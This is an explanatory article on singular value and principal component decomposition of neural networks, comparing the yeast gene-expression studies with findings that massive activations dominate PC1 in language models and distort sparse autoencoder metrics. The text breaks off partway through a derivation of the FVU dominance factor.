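# Singular value and principal component decomposition of neural networks: do the modes mean anything?

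## What is a mode of a neural network, and how is it computed?

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any table of numbers as a sum of simpler tables, called modes, ranked from largest to smallest. Principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method developed by Karl Pearson in 1901 and Harold Hotelling in 1933, is the same operation applied to data after subtracting the average. Both apply to neural networks because a trained network consists largely of tables of numbers, and running it produces more of them.

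Jeffrey Elman used PCA in 1991 to follow the internal state of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks. Biologists have used the same mathematics on gene-expression data, where it recovered the cell cycle of yeast. For neural networks, it is less clear whether the modes mean anything, whether they recur, and which of them are noise.

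### The tables inside a language model

Most of the research concerns the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector (a list of d numbers). The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update from it and adds that update to it. The vector being updated is called the residual stream. Apart from a normalisation step that rescales the layers' inputs, its value at any depth is the starting vector plus all the updates so far.

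Activations are the values a network computes while processing an input. Recording the activation vector at one layer, of length d, for each of n tokens gives an activation matrix with n rows and d columns. Weights are the numbers learned during training, which stay fixed afterwards. A weight matrix W maps one internal vector x to another, Wx.

A layer has two main parts. The first, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), multiplies the vector by a weight matrix that usually maps it into a much larger space, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate there, and maps the result back with a second matrix. The coordinates of the larger space are the MLP's neurons. The second part is a set of attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. Each head has four weight matrices (query, key, value and output), which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda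 and colleagues, 2021) groups into two products that are easier to analyse. The QK matrix, W_Qᵀ W_K, determines where the head attends. For residual vectors h at the current token and h′ at another, the attention score is proportional to hᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K h′. The OV matrix, W_O W_V, determines what the head writes. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) describes the OV side as the opaque half, because anyone can plot an attention pattern, but the vector that the head moves is a dense list of numbers with no obvious labels.

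A feature is a direction or small subspace of the activations that represents a consistent property and plays a role in the network's computation. Barez and colleagues require that a feature both predict the presence of a concept and be causally relevant to that concept. Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions. At most d directions can be mutually perpendicular in d dimensions, but many more can be nearly perpendicular. The hypothesis that large language models use superposition is well supported but not yet established.

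A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller model that researchers train to rebuild activations by combining a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that these directions are features. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, so different seeds give independent runs. Ablation means removing a component from a network to measure the effect on the network's output.

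### The decomposition

Let M be any matrix with n rows and p columns. Its SVD is

M = U S Vᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

The columns u₁, u₂, … of U are the left singular vectors, and the columns v₁, v₂, … of V are the right singular vectors. The vectors in each set have length one and are at right angles to each other. S is a diagonal matrix that holds the r singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ > 0, where r is the rank of M. Each term σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ is a mode, which is an n by p matrix of rank one whose rows are all multiples of vᵢᵀ.

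An explainer, *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD*, builds the decomposition of a matrix M one vector at a time. The first vector, v₁, is the unit vector that M stretches the most. The length of Mv₁ is σ₁ and its direction is u₁. The next vector, v₂, is the one M stretches the most among the unit vectors at right angles to v₁, and so on until nothing is left to stretch. The u's are also orthogonal. If Mv₁ and Mv₂ were not at right angles, tilting v₁ slightly towards or away from v₂ would produce a longer output, so v₁ would not be the vector that M stretches the most.

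When a weight matrix M is applied to an input x, the product Mx is the sum of σᵢ(vᵢᵀx)uᵢ. Each mode takes the component of x along an input direction vᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ, and outputs the result along a direction uᵢ. The same explainer compares modes to the neurons of an MLP, which also have an input and an output direction. Unlike modes, neurons apply a nonlinear function, and they usually outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream, so their directions cannot all be orthogonal.

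The ranking matters because, as Eckart and Young proved in 1936, no matrix of rank k is closer to M in squared error than the sum of the first k modes. The squared entries of M add up to σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σᵣ², and keeping only the first k modes leaves an error equal to the sum of the remaining σᵢ².

No other matrix of rank k approximates M with a smaller squared error. The rows of any rank-k matrix lie in some k-dimensional subspace, so at best the matrix reproduces the part of M that falls inside that subspace. This part has a sum of squares c₁σ₁² + c₂σ₂² + …, where cᵢ is the squared length of the projection of vᵢ onto the subspace. Each cᵢ is at most 1, and together they add up to at most k. The sum of squares is therefore largest when cᵢ is 1 for the k largest singular values and 0 for the rest, which is what truncation achieves, though this guarantee doesn't extend to other measures of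 error.

### Principal components, with an example by hand

In PCA the matrix is a table of data X, with one row per observation, and the analyst first centres it by subtracting from each column its mean. The covariance matrix of the data is then C = XᵀX/(n−1), and substituting the SVD of X gives C = V S² Vᵀ/(n−1). The right singular vectors are therefore the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the variance of the data along vᵢ is σᵢ²/(n−1). These vectors are the principal components (PCs), and PC1 is the direction of greatest variance. (Statisticians often keep the name for the coordinates of the data along these directions, a difference in usage that Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, call confusing.)

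The explained variance of a component is its share of the total squared deviation from the mean, which equals σᵢ² divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. Analysts commonly keep just enough components to reach a set percentage of the total. Jolliffe and Cadima give 70% as a common but subjective cut-off.

For example, the four points (2,1), (1,2), (−2,−1) and (−1,−2) form the rows of a matrix X whose columns both have mean zero. The squares in each column add up to 10, and the products of the two coordinates add up to 8, so XᵀX has 10 on the diagonal and 8 off it. Multiplying this matrix by (1,1) gives (18,18), and multiplying it by (1,−1) gives (2,−2), so the eigenvalues are 18 and 2. The singular values are their square roots, about 4.24 and 1.41. PC1 runs along (1,1) and accounts for 18/20, or 90%, of the variance. PC2 runs along (1,−1) and accounts for the other 10%. If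 we keep only PC1, the points (2,1) and (1,2) both become (1.5,1.5), and the total squared error over all four points is 2, which matches the theorem.

Centring can change which mode comes first. Suppose we move all four points by (10,−10) and skip the subtraction of the mean. The diagonal entries become 410 and the off-diagonal ones −392, with eigenvalues 802 along (1,−1) and 18 along (1,1). The direction that was weak now holds almost 98% of the sum of squares, only because the mean lies along it. *randPedPCA*, a paper on PCA for animal and plant pedigrees, warns that without centring, the first component tends to represent the distance of the column means from zero. The other modes may change little. In the example, the old PC1 is still there in second place, and Jolliffe and Cadima report that the two versions of the analysis are often more similar than one would expect, particularly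 when the mean is large. Some fields use "SVD" to mean only the uncentred version, so it helps to check which one a study ran.

PCA also depends on the units of each coordinate. If we double the second coordinate of the original four points, PC1 changes from (0.71, 0.71) to about (0.40, 0.92) and its share of the variance rises to 94%, although the points carry the same information as before. The usual remedy is to divide each column by its standard deviation, which makes the result independent of units. This step is less natural for a residual stream than for a table of lengths and weights, because nothing in the residual stream singles out the individual coordinates. Rescaling them one by one makes the result depend on axes that may have no special role.

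The sign of a mode is also arbitrary, because reversing the signs of both uᵢ and vᵢ leaves their product unchanged, so "positive on PC1" means nothing until someone fixes a convention. When singular values are equal, the directions of the vectors are arbitrary too. For example, the points (1,0), (0,1), (−1,0) and (0,−1) have the same variance in every direction, so any pair of perpendicular axes is a valid set of PCs. *Seven confluence principles*, a statistical study of atomic charges, gives the general rule that any rotation within the space of equal eigenvalues produces equally good eigenvectors. This space, called a degenerate subspace, is well defined, but the individual vectors that the software prints are not. When the values are only nearly equal, the vectors are unique in theory apart from sign, but a small change in the data can rotate them by a large angle.

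### Activation modes and weight modes

An activation matrix and a weight matrix are both tables, and the same line of code decomposes either. The results answer different questions.

Activation modes show the directions in which a layer's values vary across a chosen set of texts, so computer programs may well give different PCs from news articles. Weight modes can be computed without any data, and show which input directions a matrix amplifies, which it almost removes, and which output direction each one maps to. For an OV matrix, the right singular vectors are directions that the head reads from the residual stream, and the left ones are directions that it writes. A QK matrix compares two vectors instead of transforming one. Each of its modes pairs a direction at the current token with a direction at the other token, and adds to the attention score when both are present with matching signs.

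Weight modes have a similar scaling problem. Barez and colleagues note that researchers can absorb most of the transformer's normalisation step into the neighbouring weights. This changes the matrix they decompose and, in general, its singular vectors.

The two kinds of mode are related, and a short calculation shows how. Suppose the inputs x to a weight matrix W have covariance C. The variance of the output along any direction a is the variance of aᵀWx, which equals aᵀ(W C Wᵀ)a. The covariance of the outputs is therefore W C Wᵀ, and its eigenvectors are the output PCs. If C is a multiple of the identity, C = cI, this becomes

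W C Wᵀ = c W Wᵀ = c U S² Uᵀ

and the left singular vectors of W are the output PCs, in the same order, with variances cσᵢ². (Where singular values coincide, the agreement is between subspaces.) A fixed bias added to the output changes nothing, since it drops out of the covariance. A nonlinear function does matter, so the result applies to the linear maps inside an MLP and not to the MLP as a whole.

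The condition is demanding because it requires the inputs to vary equally in all directions, in which case a PCA of the inputs would return a single degenerate subspace. Under the weaker condition that the input PCs line up with the right singular vectors of W, the output PCs are still the left singular vectors, but their order may differ. For example, suppose the inputs have variance 1 along a direction that W amplifies three times, and variance 100 along a direction that W does not scale. The output variances are 9 and 100, so PCA ranks the second direction first, while the SVD ranks it second.

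The singular vectors of the weights generally differ from the PCs of the activations. Suppose a matrix triples the first coordinate of the four points in the example and keeps the second. Its leading weight mode writes along the first axis, (1,0), but the leading PC of the outputs points along roughly (0.96, 0.27), about 15 degrees away, because the two input coordinates are correlated. Evidence that the singular vectors of the weights are meaningful therefore doesn't show that the PCs of the activations are, or the reverse.

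### What a mode might be asked to be

A mode might be a good summary of the data, a readable concept, or a part of the computation. The Eckart–Young theorem settles only whether it is a good summary as measured by squared error.

A component is readable if people can tell what its vector means. Jolliffe and Cadima give a clear example using nine measurements on 88 fossil teeth. PC1, which accounts for 78.8% of the variance, gives all nine measurements the same sign and represents overall size. PC2, which accounts for 16.7%, contrasts the three length measurements with the other six, which concern height and width, and describes shape. Unlike those measurements, the columns of a residual stream have no names, so a researcher has to work out the meaning of a PC indirectly, for instance from the inputs that score highest on it. A component also may not match a single concept, because PCA forces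 its directions to be orthogonal, while features may overlap, and ranks them by variance, which may not reflect what a concept contributes. Barez and colleagues report that in recent benchmarks PCA did worse than most alternatives, including SAEs, at both detecting concepts and steering a model's behaviour, though it beat SAEs in some tests of where a model holds a given piece of information.

Whether a mode is part of the computation depends on what the rest of the network does with it. If a direction holds a large share of the variance but every later weight matrix sends it close to zero, removing it would hardly change the output. A mode with little variance can also matter a great deal. In the four-point example, only the component with 10% of the variance separates (2,1) from (1,2), so a later layer whose output depends on which coordinate is larger would fail without it.

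## What did the method find in gene-expression data, and what carries over?

In 2000, two research groups applied SVD to measurements of gene activity, and both reported that a few modes captured most of the variation across thousands of genes. Their work on yeast is a useful comparison for neural networks because they could check the modes against facts that the decomposition had not used. They knew the time of each sample, and biologists had already identified many of the genes involved in the cell cycle.

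### The yeast cell cycle, step by step

A cell expresses a gene by copying it into messenger RNA, and a DNA microarray measures the amount of that RNA for thousands of genes in one sample. In *Singular value decomposition for genome-wide expression data processing and modeling*, Alter, Brown and Botstein (2000) arranged such measurements in a matrix with one row per gene and one column per sample. They called the singular vectors over samples eigengenes and the singular vectors over genes eigenarrays. An eigengene is a pattern over time that many genes share, and the matching eigenarray lists how strongly each gene follows it.

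Alter and colleagues first analysed data from an experiment by Spellman and colleagues on budding yeast. Cells in an ordinary culture are at different stages of division, so an average over the culture hides the cycle. Spellman and colleagues therefore used elutriation, which separates cells by size, to start with cells at roughly the same stage. They took 14 samples at 30-minute intervals over 390 minutes, about one cell cycle. Each entry in the matrix is a gene's expression in a sample divided by its expression in an unsynchronised culture. Alter and colleagues kept the 5,981 genes that had no missing values.

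Alter and colleagues did not centre the data first. The leading eigengene was almost flat over time and held more than 90% of the sum of squares, while the next three oscillated and held about 3%, 1% and 0.5%. A rule that keeps just enough components to reach 70% of the total, or even 90%, would have kept only the flat one. They interpreted the flat eigengene as a steady level of expression plus constants that the experiment had added, and subtracted it. This is close to subtracting each gene's average over time, which is the first step in *A novel analysis of gene array data*, a later study of 5,716 yeast genes in 15 samples.

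To remove differences in scale, they then squared every remaining entry, took the logarithm, and computed the SVD of the resulting table. Its leading component held more than 80% of that table's sum of squares and was again nearly flat over time, so it mostly described a fixed size of fluctuation for each gene. They removed this component too, and converted the table back to ordinary values with the original signs. This is similar to dividing each gene's values by their typical deviation.

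The two leading eigengenes each accounted for about 20% of the expression in the normalised table. One followed a sine and the other a cosine, both with a period of 390 minutes. Both curves started 30 minutes late, a thirteenth of a cycle, which Alter and colleagues interpreted as the delay between the start of the experiment and G1, the stage in which a cell grows before copying its DNA. The cosine faded to zero in the last two samples, perhaps because the cells were no longer synchronised.

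Alter and colleagues measured how evenly the spectrum was spread with an entropy that is 0 when one mode holds everything and 1 when all modes hold equal shares. The two filters raised it from 0.14 to 0.88. The filters do not seem to have created the cycle, since it was already present in the raw data. There, the third eigengene fitted a sine of the right period, and the second and fourth fitted a cosine apart from a brief change at the start. These three modes together held less than 5% of the total.

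The two wave-like modes have almost equal singular values, so they form a nearly degenerate subspace in which the choice of axes is largely arbitrary. Any sine wave of a given period is a weighted sum of a sine and a cosine of that period: sin(ωt − φ) = cos φ sin ωt − sin φ cos ωt. Rotating the pair of modes therefore only changes which point in the cycle counts as the start. The cycle corresponds to the plane that the two modes span, and it would be a mistake to look for a separate biological process behind each vector.

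### Checks against known times and known genes

SVD ignores the order of the samples, so shuffling the columns of the matrix would only shuffle the entries of each eigengene in the same way. The sampling times could therefore serve as a check. Alter and colleagues placed each sample in the plane of the two leading eigenarrays and sorted the samples by angle, and this order was similar to the known order of the cell-cycle stages. All the samples except the eleventh had at least 25% of their normalised expression in this plane. The check is weaker than it looks, though, because the 390-minute period is also the length of the recording, and smooth measurements can produce wave-like components without any cycle.

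The genes provided another check. Spellman and colleagues had classified 784 of the 5,981 genes as regulated by the cell cycle, and 641 of these, or 82%, had more than 25% of their normalised expression in the plane of the two leading eigengenes. The paper does not compare this count with chance, but a rough baseline is easy to calculate. For a random direction in d dimensions, the probability that more than a share s of its squared length falls in a given plane is

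(1 − s)^((d−2)/2)

With s = 0.25 and one dimension for each of the 14 samples, this is 0.75⁶, or 18%. The first filter removed one dimension, and with the remaining 13 it is 21%. So random directions would put about 140 to 160 of the 784 genes over the threshold.

That baseline makes the method look better than it should, because SVD finds the plane that holds as much of the data as possible. The plane holds about 40% of the normalised expression of all the genes together, so an average gene passes the 25% threshold whether or not it is related to the cell cycle. If the genes followed a normal distribution with 40% of the variance in the plane, split equally between its two axes, and the rest spread evenly over the other dimensions, about 62% of them would exceed the threshold. On this estimate, the share of genes above the threshold is about 20 percentage points higher for labelled genes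 than for the others, compared with about 60 points higher using the random baseline. The fairest comparison would use the actual share among the genes that Spellman and colleagues did not label, which the article doesn't give.

A gene's angle should indicate the stage at which it peaks, but grouping the genes by angle into five stages gave somewhat different groups from Spellman's. Alter and colleagues suggested that poor synchronisation caused the difference. They also showed that when all the genes are sorted by angle, the eigenarrays follow a sine and a cosine across the genes. This adds little evidence, since sorting by angle gives roughly the same curves for any cloud of points spread evenly around the origin.

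Their second data set tested the interpretation more directly because it included interventions. It covered 4,579 genes in 22 samples. Eighteen samples followed a culture over about two cell cycles, after a mating pheromone called α factor had synchronised the cells. The other four came from strains in which the experimenters had overactivated a single gene, CLN3 in two samples and CLB2 in the other two. Both genes encode cyclins, proteins that help drive the cell from one stage to the next. CLN3 acts around the transition from G1 to S, the stage in which the cell copies its DNA, and CLB2 acts around the transition from G2 to M, the stage in which it divides.

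After normalisation, three eigengenes captured about 20% of the overall expression each. Alter and colleagues treated their singular values as equal and rotated the vectors to make them easier to interpret. Two of the rotated eigengenes followed a sine and a cosine with a period of 66 minutes. The sine was high in the samples with overactive CLN3 and low in those with overactive CLB2, as the two genes' roles would suggest. The grouping of genes into stages also matched Spellman's much better than in the first data set.

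This is better evidence than the shape of a curve, because the experimenters changed a known cause and the mode changed in the expected direction. But the researchers chose the rotation and computed the modes from a matrix that included the four samples. A stricter test would have computed and rotated the modes using only the 18 time-course samples, then projected the other four onto them.

### Similar modes in other data sets

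The other paper from 2000, *Fundamental patterns underlying gene expression profiles* by Holter, Mitra and colleagues, made the broader claim that a few fundamental patterns orchestrate the response of the whole genome. They analysed several published data sets and called the patterns they obtained "characteristic modes". Two or three modes were enough to describe the vast majority of the data, according to *A cell of few modes*, Walgate's news report on the work. In the cell-cycle data, expression changed smoothly, with roughly equal numbers of changes per unit of time, whereas biologists had thought that genes switched on and off in large, discrete groups. The paper's abstract also reports that the modes of response to environmental changes are similar in yeast and human cells.

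The compression alone does not justify that conclusion. Samples taken shortly after one another resemble each other, so a short, smooth time series will usually compress into a few modes whatever mechanism produced it. A follow-up study, *Dynamic modeling of gene expression data*, uses a 2 by 2 matrix to map the values of two modes at one time to their values at the next, and calculates a period from that matrix. The yeast cell-cycle data give 115 minutes, a plausible length for a cycle. The same formula gives 12.8 hours for sporulation, in which yeast cells turn into spores. Sporulation is not a repeating cycle, so getting a period from a two-mode model does not prove that the underlying process repeats.

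The cell-cycle modes have better support, because they appeared again in another group's measurements. Wall, Rechtsteiner and Rocha (2003), in *Singular value decomposition and principal component analysis*, used Cho and colleagues' yeast data, which covered 17 time points ten minutes apart. They took logarithms, gave each gene a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and dropped about 3,200 of the roughly 6,200 genes because these showed mainly random fluctuations. The first eigengene then resembled a steady decay, and the second and third were cyclic. The cyclic plane therefore had a different rank than in the earlier analysis, even though the data were already centred and scaled. Wall and colleagues also caution that a single component need not be biologically meaningful, although researchers sometimes equate the number of important components with the number of underlying processes.

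Comparing two species is harder, because a yeast gene and a human gene are not the same variable and two separate SVDs produce vectors with different entries. Alter, Brown and Botstein (2003), in *Generalized singular value decomposition for comparative analysis of genome-scale expression data sets*, dealt with this by decomposing two matrices together:

E₁ = U₁S₁Y and E₂ = U₂S₂Y

The two data sets share the rows of Y, which are patterns over the samples. Each data set has its own matrix U, which describes how its genes follow these patterns, and its own diagonal matrix S of weights. The columns of each U are orthogonal, but the shared patterns need not be. If a pattern has weights s₁ and s₂ in the two data sets, its angular distance is arctan(s₁/s₂) − π/4. This is zero when the pattern has equal weight in both, and it approaches π/4 when the pattern belongs only to the first data set and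 −π/4 when it belongs only to the second.

They applied this to 4,523 yeast genes and 12,056 human gene clones, with 18 samples from each species. The yeast samples covered two cell cycles at seven-minute intervals, and the human samples covered two and a half cycles at two-hour intervals. Of the 18 shared patterns, they assigned six to a cell cycle common to both species. They assigned two others to the yeast's response to the pheromone and two to the human cells' stress response, both side effects of synchronising the cultures.

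The six "common" patterns are less alike in the two species than that label suggests. Three of them complete two periods over the 18 samples and have slightly more weight in the yeast data. The other three complete two and a half periods and have more weight in the human data, so each group matches the timing of one experiment. The cutoff between common and exclusive patterns was also loose. On the human side, it was an angular distance of −π/6, where a pattern has only about a quarter as much weight in the yeast data as in the human data. The method also depends on pairing the samples one to one, and here it paired the yeast and human samples in order, although the two cultures began at different stages.

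Two results from individual genes are more convincing. In the patterns assigned to the pheromone response, the yeast genes KAR4 and CIK1 both peak early, but in the cell-cycle patterns they peak almost half a cycle apart. This agrees with earlier laboratory work by Kurihara and colleagues, which found that the activation of CIK1 depends on KAR4 during mating but not during ordinary division. The cell-cycle patterns also picked out 14 of 16 human histone genes that traditional methods had linked to the cell cycle but an analysis of their overall expression had missed. The expression of most histones reaches an early minimum in the stress patterns, which may have hidden their cycle in the overall expression.

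*DISCO-SCA and Properly Applied GSVD as Swinging Methods* later re-analysed the first 12 samples of the same yeast and human data, after centring and scaling each gene to avoid a dominant component that reflects only absolute differences between genes. *A Higher-Order Generalized Singular Value Decomposition for Comparison of Global mRNA Expression* (Ponnapalli, Saunders and colleagues, 2011) extended the joint decomposition to more than two data sets.

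### Later evaluations of PCA on expression data

The early papers dealt with small experiments in which one process dominated. Biologists also used PCA on mixed collections of samples, hoping the leading components would reveal groups. In *Principal Component Analysis for clustering gene expression data*, Yeung and Ruzzo (2001) tested how well principal components capture such groups, and warned that different techniques can lead to very different conclusions from the same data.

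The components that PCA found depended heavily on the mix of samples. Lukk and colleagues ran PCA on 5,372 human samples from 369 tissues, cell types and disease states. Their first three PCs separated blood cells, cancerous or fast-dividing cells, and nervous tissue, while the fourth followed a measure of microarray quality, so only the first three seemed to reflect biology. Lenz, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Principal components analysis and the reported low intrinsic dimensionality of gene expression*, repeated the analysis on 7,100 other samples. Their first three PCs were similar to Lukk's, which predicted them with R² values of 0.74, 0.66 and 0.70. But their fourth PC separated liver tissue and liver cancer from the other samples, and Lukk's first five PCs barely predicted it (R² of 0.07).

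Liver samples made up 3.9% of the new collection and 1.2% of the old one. Lenz and colleagues tested whether this explained the difference by removing some of the liver samples and rerunning PCA. With 60% or less of the original 275 liver samples, the fourth PC no longer had a clear biological meaning. With 70% or 80%, it separated liver and muscle from the other samples, and with larger shares it gradually came to separate only liver.

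If a fraction f of the samples differs from the rest by a distance δ in some direction, the difference adds f(1 − f)δ² to the variance in that direction. Raising the share of liver samples from 1.2% to 3.9% roughly triples this amount, although liver cells are the same in both collections. A component's rank therefore depends on both how common a property is in the data and how large its effect is.

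The weaker components also contained biological information. The first three PCs explained about 36% of the variability in each collection. Samples of colorectal, ovarian and liver cancer overlapped on all three, but they separated clearly once Lenz and colleagues subtracted those PCs and ran PCA on the cancer samples alone. The directions they found in Lukk's data also separated the same cancers in their own collection, so the directions probably did not reflect quirks of particular studies. The patient's sex was even harder to detect. In 208 samples of B-cell lymphoma, the first four PCs did not distinguish men from women, and most of the information about sex lay in PCs 20 to 33. Only a few genes differ strongly between the sexes, mainly those on the Y chromosome, so the variance due to sex is small even though the difference is reproducible.

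These results refute the claim that expression data have only three or four meaningful dimensions, but as Lenz and colleagues acknowledge, they don't establish the true number. They also don't show that weak components are usually meaningful. Small differences in expression often don't replicate, but sex is an exception because its effect is concentrated in a few genes.

Other methods decompose the same matrix by different criteria. Saelens, Cannoodt and Saeys (2018), in *A comprehensive evaluation of module detection methods for gene expression data*, compared 42 ways of finding modules, which are groups of genes that act together. They used nine data sets from bacteria, yeast, humans and simulations. For most of these, they scored each method by how well its modules matched those in known gene regulatory networks, relative to randomly permuted versions of the known modules. Decomposition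 methods did best overall. The top ones were variants of independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent components. Independence is a stronger condition than the lack of correlation that PCA guarantees. Plain PCA came last among the five decomposition methods. With few samples, however, clustering did better than ICA.

This ranking suggests that the matrix contained more recoverable structure than PCA's axes revealed. If several regulators affect overlapping groups of genes, a method that ranks orthogonal directions by variance can easily mix their effects. But the benchmark measures only the recovery of gene groups, so it isn't evidence against using PCA to find a plane such as the one containing the yeast cycle.

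### From genes and samples to dimensions and inputs

An activation matrix has the same mathematical form as a gene-expression table, but with the rows and columns swapped. Its rows are inputs, whereas biologists usually put genes in the rows.

| Gene expression | Neural network activations |
|---|---|
| Sample | Token or other input |
| Gene | Dimension of the activation vector |
| Eigengene, a pattern over samples | Left singular vector, with one entry per input |
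| Eigenarray, a pattern over genes | Right singular vector, a direction in activation space |
| Removal of the flat eigengene | Roughly, subtraction of the mean activation |
| Overactivation of CLN3 or CLB2 | Change to an activation during a run |

Ideas have also passed from machine learning to biology. *Cycles upon cycles*, a study of the clock that times the formation of body segments in fish embryos, credits theoretical work on machine learning with inspiring its use of SVD. The first two modes reproduce the timing of the oscillations with a typical error of about 5% of a cycle.

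Several lessons carry over directly because they depend only on the mathematics. The largest mode may be a constant background, and in language models a few massive activations can have a similar effect. Two modes of similar size may together represent a single process. A property that is rare in the chosen texts can rank low among the modes even if the network represents it clearly, just as the liver component faded when there were few liver samples.

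The correspondence between genes and dimensions is much weaker. A gene is a physical unit with a name and often a known function, so a biologist can check whether the genes with the largest entries in an eigenarray have something in common. The axes of a residual stream are largely arbitrary. Apart from details of the normalisation step, an engineer could rotate every residual vector by the same orthogonal matrix, adjust the weights that read from and write to the stream, and get a network with identical outputs. The entries of every PC would change. MLP neurons are closer to genes in this respect, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately.

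This difference determines which steps of the yeast analysis a researcher can copy. The SVD, subtracting the mean, and removing a whole mode all give the same result whatever the axes are. The logarithmic filter works on individual entries, so for a residual stream it has the same drawback as dividing each column by its standard deviation.

Neural networks can provide more and cleaner samples than microarray experiments. An experiment with 14 microarrays can yield at most 14 modes, however many genes it covers, but a researcher can record activations for millions of tokens, far more than the number of dimensions. This can avoid the shortage of samples that held back ICA in the comparison by Saelens and colleagues. Activations also have no measurement error comparable to that of a microarray, because the same network gives the same values for the same input, apart from small rounding differences.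 A weak component may still be noise in another sense, either as an accident of the chosen texts or of training, or as variation that later layers ignore. To compare two networks, a researcher can give both exactly the same inputs, which avoids a doubtful pairing like that of the yeast and human samples.

Interventions on networks are also far more precise. When Alter and colleagues filtered out a mode, they changed a table of measurements, not the cells. To test a cause, they needed separate cultures with an overactive gene, and making a gene overactive in a living cell sets off many other changes. In a network, a researcher can ablate one mode partway through a run while keeping the input and all the weights the same.

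The yeast researchers had a sampling time for every column of their data and a list of genes with known roles before they interpreted any mode. Neural network data often lack comparable time labels. The tokens of a text come in a known order, but few of the properties a language model might represent rise and fall predictably with position. Without time labels, a researcher would have to infer the order of the samples from the activations themselves. A researcher who interprets a component from its highest-scoring inputs also needs to test that interpretation on other inputs.

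## What do the leading principal components of activations represent?

When a language model processes ordinary text, the first principal component (PC1) of its activations usually separates a few tokens with enormous values from all the others. PC1 accounts for most of the variance but carries very little information about the text. Researchers have found PCs with a recognisable meaning mainly by designing inputs so that a chosen property varied and most other differences averaged out.

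### A few tokens can produce almost all the variance

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ran Wikipedia text through ten language models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They recorded each model's residual stream after a middle layer and subtracted the mean. The first principal component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

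The cause is massive activations, which are very large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. Early MLPs write these values, which help create attention sinks, tokens that draw strong attention whatever the text is about. In the yeast data, subtracting each gene's average removed the flat eigengene because every sample shared it. Subtracting the mean doesn't remove massive activations, because only some tokens have them.

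The formula behind the liver component also shows how so few tokens can dominate. If a fraction f of the tokens lies a distance δ from the rest along one direction, and the variance in all the other directions adds up to V, PC1's share is

w₁ = f(1 − f)δ² / (f(1 − f)δ² + V)

In GPT-2, about 1.4% of tokens (f = 0.014) have unusually long activation vectors. For these tokens to bring the first component's share of the variance, w₁, to 97%, their distance δ from the other tokens along that component must be about 48 times √V, the typical deviation of a token in all the other directions combined.

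A few tokens with unusually long vectors can dominate the first principal component (PC1). In an early layer of Qwen3-8B-Base, PC1 accounted for 99.7% of the variance. After Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8% of tokens whose vectors were more than five times the median length, the new PC1 accounted for 2.9%.

PC1's dominance results from training and varies with depth. In Pythia-160M, a small 12-layer model, PC1 accounts for 5% of the variance at the input and 10% after the first layer. Its share jumps to 59% after the third layer and 93% after the fourth, stays above 87% for the next five layers, and is 6% after the final normalisation step. In untrained copies of the same network, PC1's share never exceeds about 5%.

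Researchers often drop the first token of each text because massive activations tend to occur there, but this works only for some models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduces PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, while in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%. The Llama result also depends on a special marker that the model's software adds at the start of every text. When Delisle and Tan turned the marker off, PC1 still accounted for 91% of the variance after they dropped the first token.

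### PC1 matters to the model but carries little information about the text

In Pythia-1.4B, a token's position on PC1 has a correlation above 0.999 with the length of its activation vector. Delisle and Tan tested what else PC1 could predict in eight of the models. On held-out articles, PC1 explained at most 1.4% of the variance in how common a token is, while the rest of the activation explained 92% to 94%. PC1 also explained at most 6% of the variance in how uncertain the model was about the next token.

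PC1 predicted a token's position in the text with an R² of 0.17 to 0.26, but in most models the better ones among 32 random directions did about as well. A random direction overlaps slightly with PC1, and PC1 has so much variance that this overlap accounts for most of the variation along the random direction too. For random directions at right angles to PC1, R² fell to between 0.02 and 0.08.

Classifiers trained to recognise the sentiment, topic or emotion of a text from only the PC1 component of its average activation had an average accuracy of 38% to 40% over four tasks, where random guessing would give about 35%. Classifiers that used the whole activation averaged 79% to 86%, and removing PC1 made almost no difference to their accuracy.

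The model may still need PC1. To test this, Delisle and Tan replaced each token's PC1 value with the average over all tokens and measured the loss, which is the average negative log probability the model assigns to the correct next token. They then repeated the test using the average for tokens at the same position in the text.

| Model | PC1 share, all tokens | PC1 share, first token dropped | Normal loss | Loss with overall average | Loss with average for the position |
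|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 3.15 | 3.69 | 3.29 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |

In Qwen, overwriting the leading principal component with its overall average cut the typical probability of the correct token by a factor of about 350. Doing the same to a random direction changed the loss by about 0.01 or less in all four models.

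The last column suggests that PC1 acts as a fixed part of the model in GPT-2 and Llama, which work normally as long as the first token gets its usual large value, whatever the text. In Pythia and Qwen, massive activations also occur later in the text, where position alone doesn't predict them, and using the average for the position restores only part of the lost performance.

In another experiment, removing the PC1 direction from the output of a single early MLP in Llama raised the loss from 2.60 to 10.91. Restoring the original PC1 value at the middle layer only lowered the loss to 10.82, so the layers in between probably depend on PC1.

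### The dominance factor

A dominant PC1 also distorts the usual score for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Researchers commonly report the fraction of variance an SAE explains, or equivalently the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the SAE's squared error divided by the total variance.

The error splits into a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it, and the squares of the two parts add up. If PC1 holds a share w₁ of the variance, then

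FVU_total = w₁ · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) · FVU_rest

where the last two FVUs measure the error along PC1 and outside it, each relative to the variance there. SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and

FVU_rest / FVU_total ≈ 1/(1 − w₁)

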